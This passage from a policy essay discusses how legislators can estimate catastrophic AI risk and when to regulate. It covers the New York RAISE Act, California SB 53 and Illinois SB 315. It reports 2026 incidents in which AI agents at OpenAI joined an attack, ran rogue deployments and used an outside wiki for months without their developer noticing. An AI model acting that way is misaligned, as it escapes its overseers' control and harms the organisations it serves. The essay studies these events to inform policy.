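Suppose two senators both put the first term, the chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability, at 10 percent. One puts the second and third terms at 10 percent and 1 percent, so her estimate of the risk is 0.01 percent. The other puts both at 50 percent and gets 2.5 percent. Then a witness demonstrates the ability, and the first term rises to 100 percent. Both estimates should rise tenfold, to 0.1 percent and 25 percent, but they still differ by a factor of 250.

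Real incidents can provide evidence about the other two terms. Ng's estimate of one in ten million assumed a more than 99 percent chance that other AI systems would raise the alarm about a rogue one or stop it. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined the attack, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Ng was probably thinking of systems from different companies, which might have behaved better than agents built by one developer. Still, a senator who had accepted his figure in 2023 now had a reason to increase it and could identify which step in the estimate had changed.

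### Waiting for better evidence

Legislators who wait for strong evidence of a catastrophic danger may get it too late. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that Bengio chairs, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, published in February 2026, reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and gives no overall probability of catastrophe. According to slides about the dilemma on the website of the California State Assembly's privacy committee, early rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared. The slides rate loss of control as "Extreme severity" and "Unknown likelihood".

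One measure they recommend is mandatory liability insurance. To set a premium, an insurer would have to estimate how likely the AI system is to cause harm. The law would therefore shift that estimate from legislators to companies that could lose money by getting it wrong. But insurers rely on accident records, and they have none for the worst cases.

The value of acting early can be put roughly as follows. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *q* the probability that clear evidence of a real danger would come too late, *D* the loss from a catastrophe and *c* the cost of a law that would prevent it. Passing the law now is worthwhile when

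*p* × *q* × *D* > *c*.

If clear warnings always came in time, *q* would be zero, and waiting would be the better choice however high p(doom) was. None of the familiar risk figures includes an estimate of *q*.

The incidents of 2026 can be used to argue both for and against waiting for incidents before legislating. Hobbhahn called them "our warning shots" and told senators, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." An opponent could reply that legislatures should wait for warning shots, and that these came while the damage was still small. But the companies didn't always notice their own incidents. According to Stan, agents at OpenAI used a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers found them by searching the internet.

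Legislatures are also slow. California took about 20 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it in March 2025. Hobbhahn told the Senate that companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. If he is right, the systems that worry him could already exist by the time a legislature that starts work after the next serious incident finishes. METR published its finding about rogue deployments at most a few months before the Hugging Face breach, far too little time for Congress to pass a law.

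### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than a year before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the law can't be a response to it. The version that passed defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Like SB 1047, the bill defined critical harm by particular kinds of damage, without reference to the chance of extinction.

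As first passed, New York's RAISE Act barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, which emphasizes disclosure. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, so the state will collect some of the evidence that legislators lacked when they wrote the law.

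Under Illinois's SB 315, auditors assess whether a company is following its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In an early text of Trahan's federal proposal, auditors would also judge whether the company's measures were adequate for catastrophic risks.

An auditor can do the Illinois job by comparing a company's promises with its records, but the federal job would take much more judgment. Test results would show what a model can do, but to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, the auditor would have to judge how likely they are to fail and how much risk is acceptable. Two auditors who disagree as much as Ng and Bourgon could read the same results and reach opposite conclusions.
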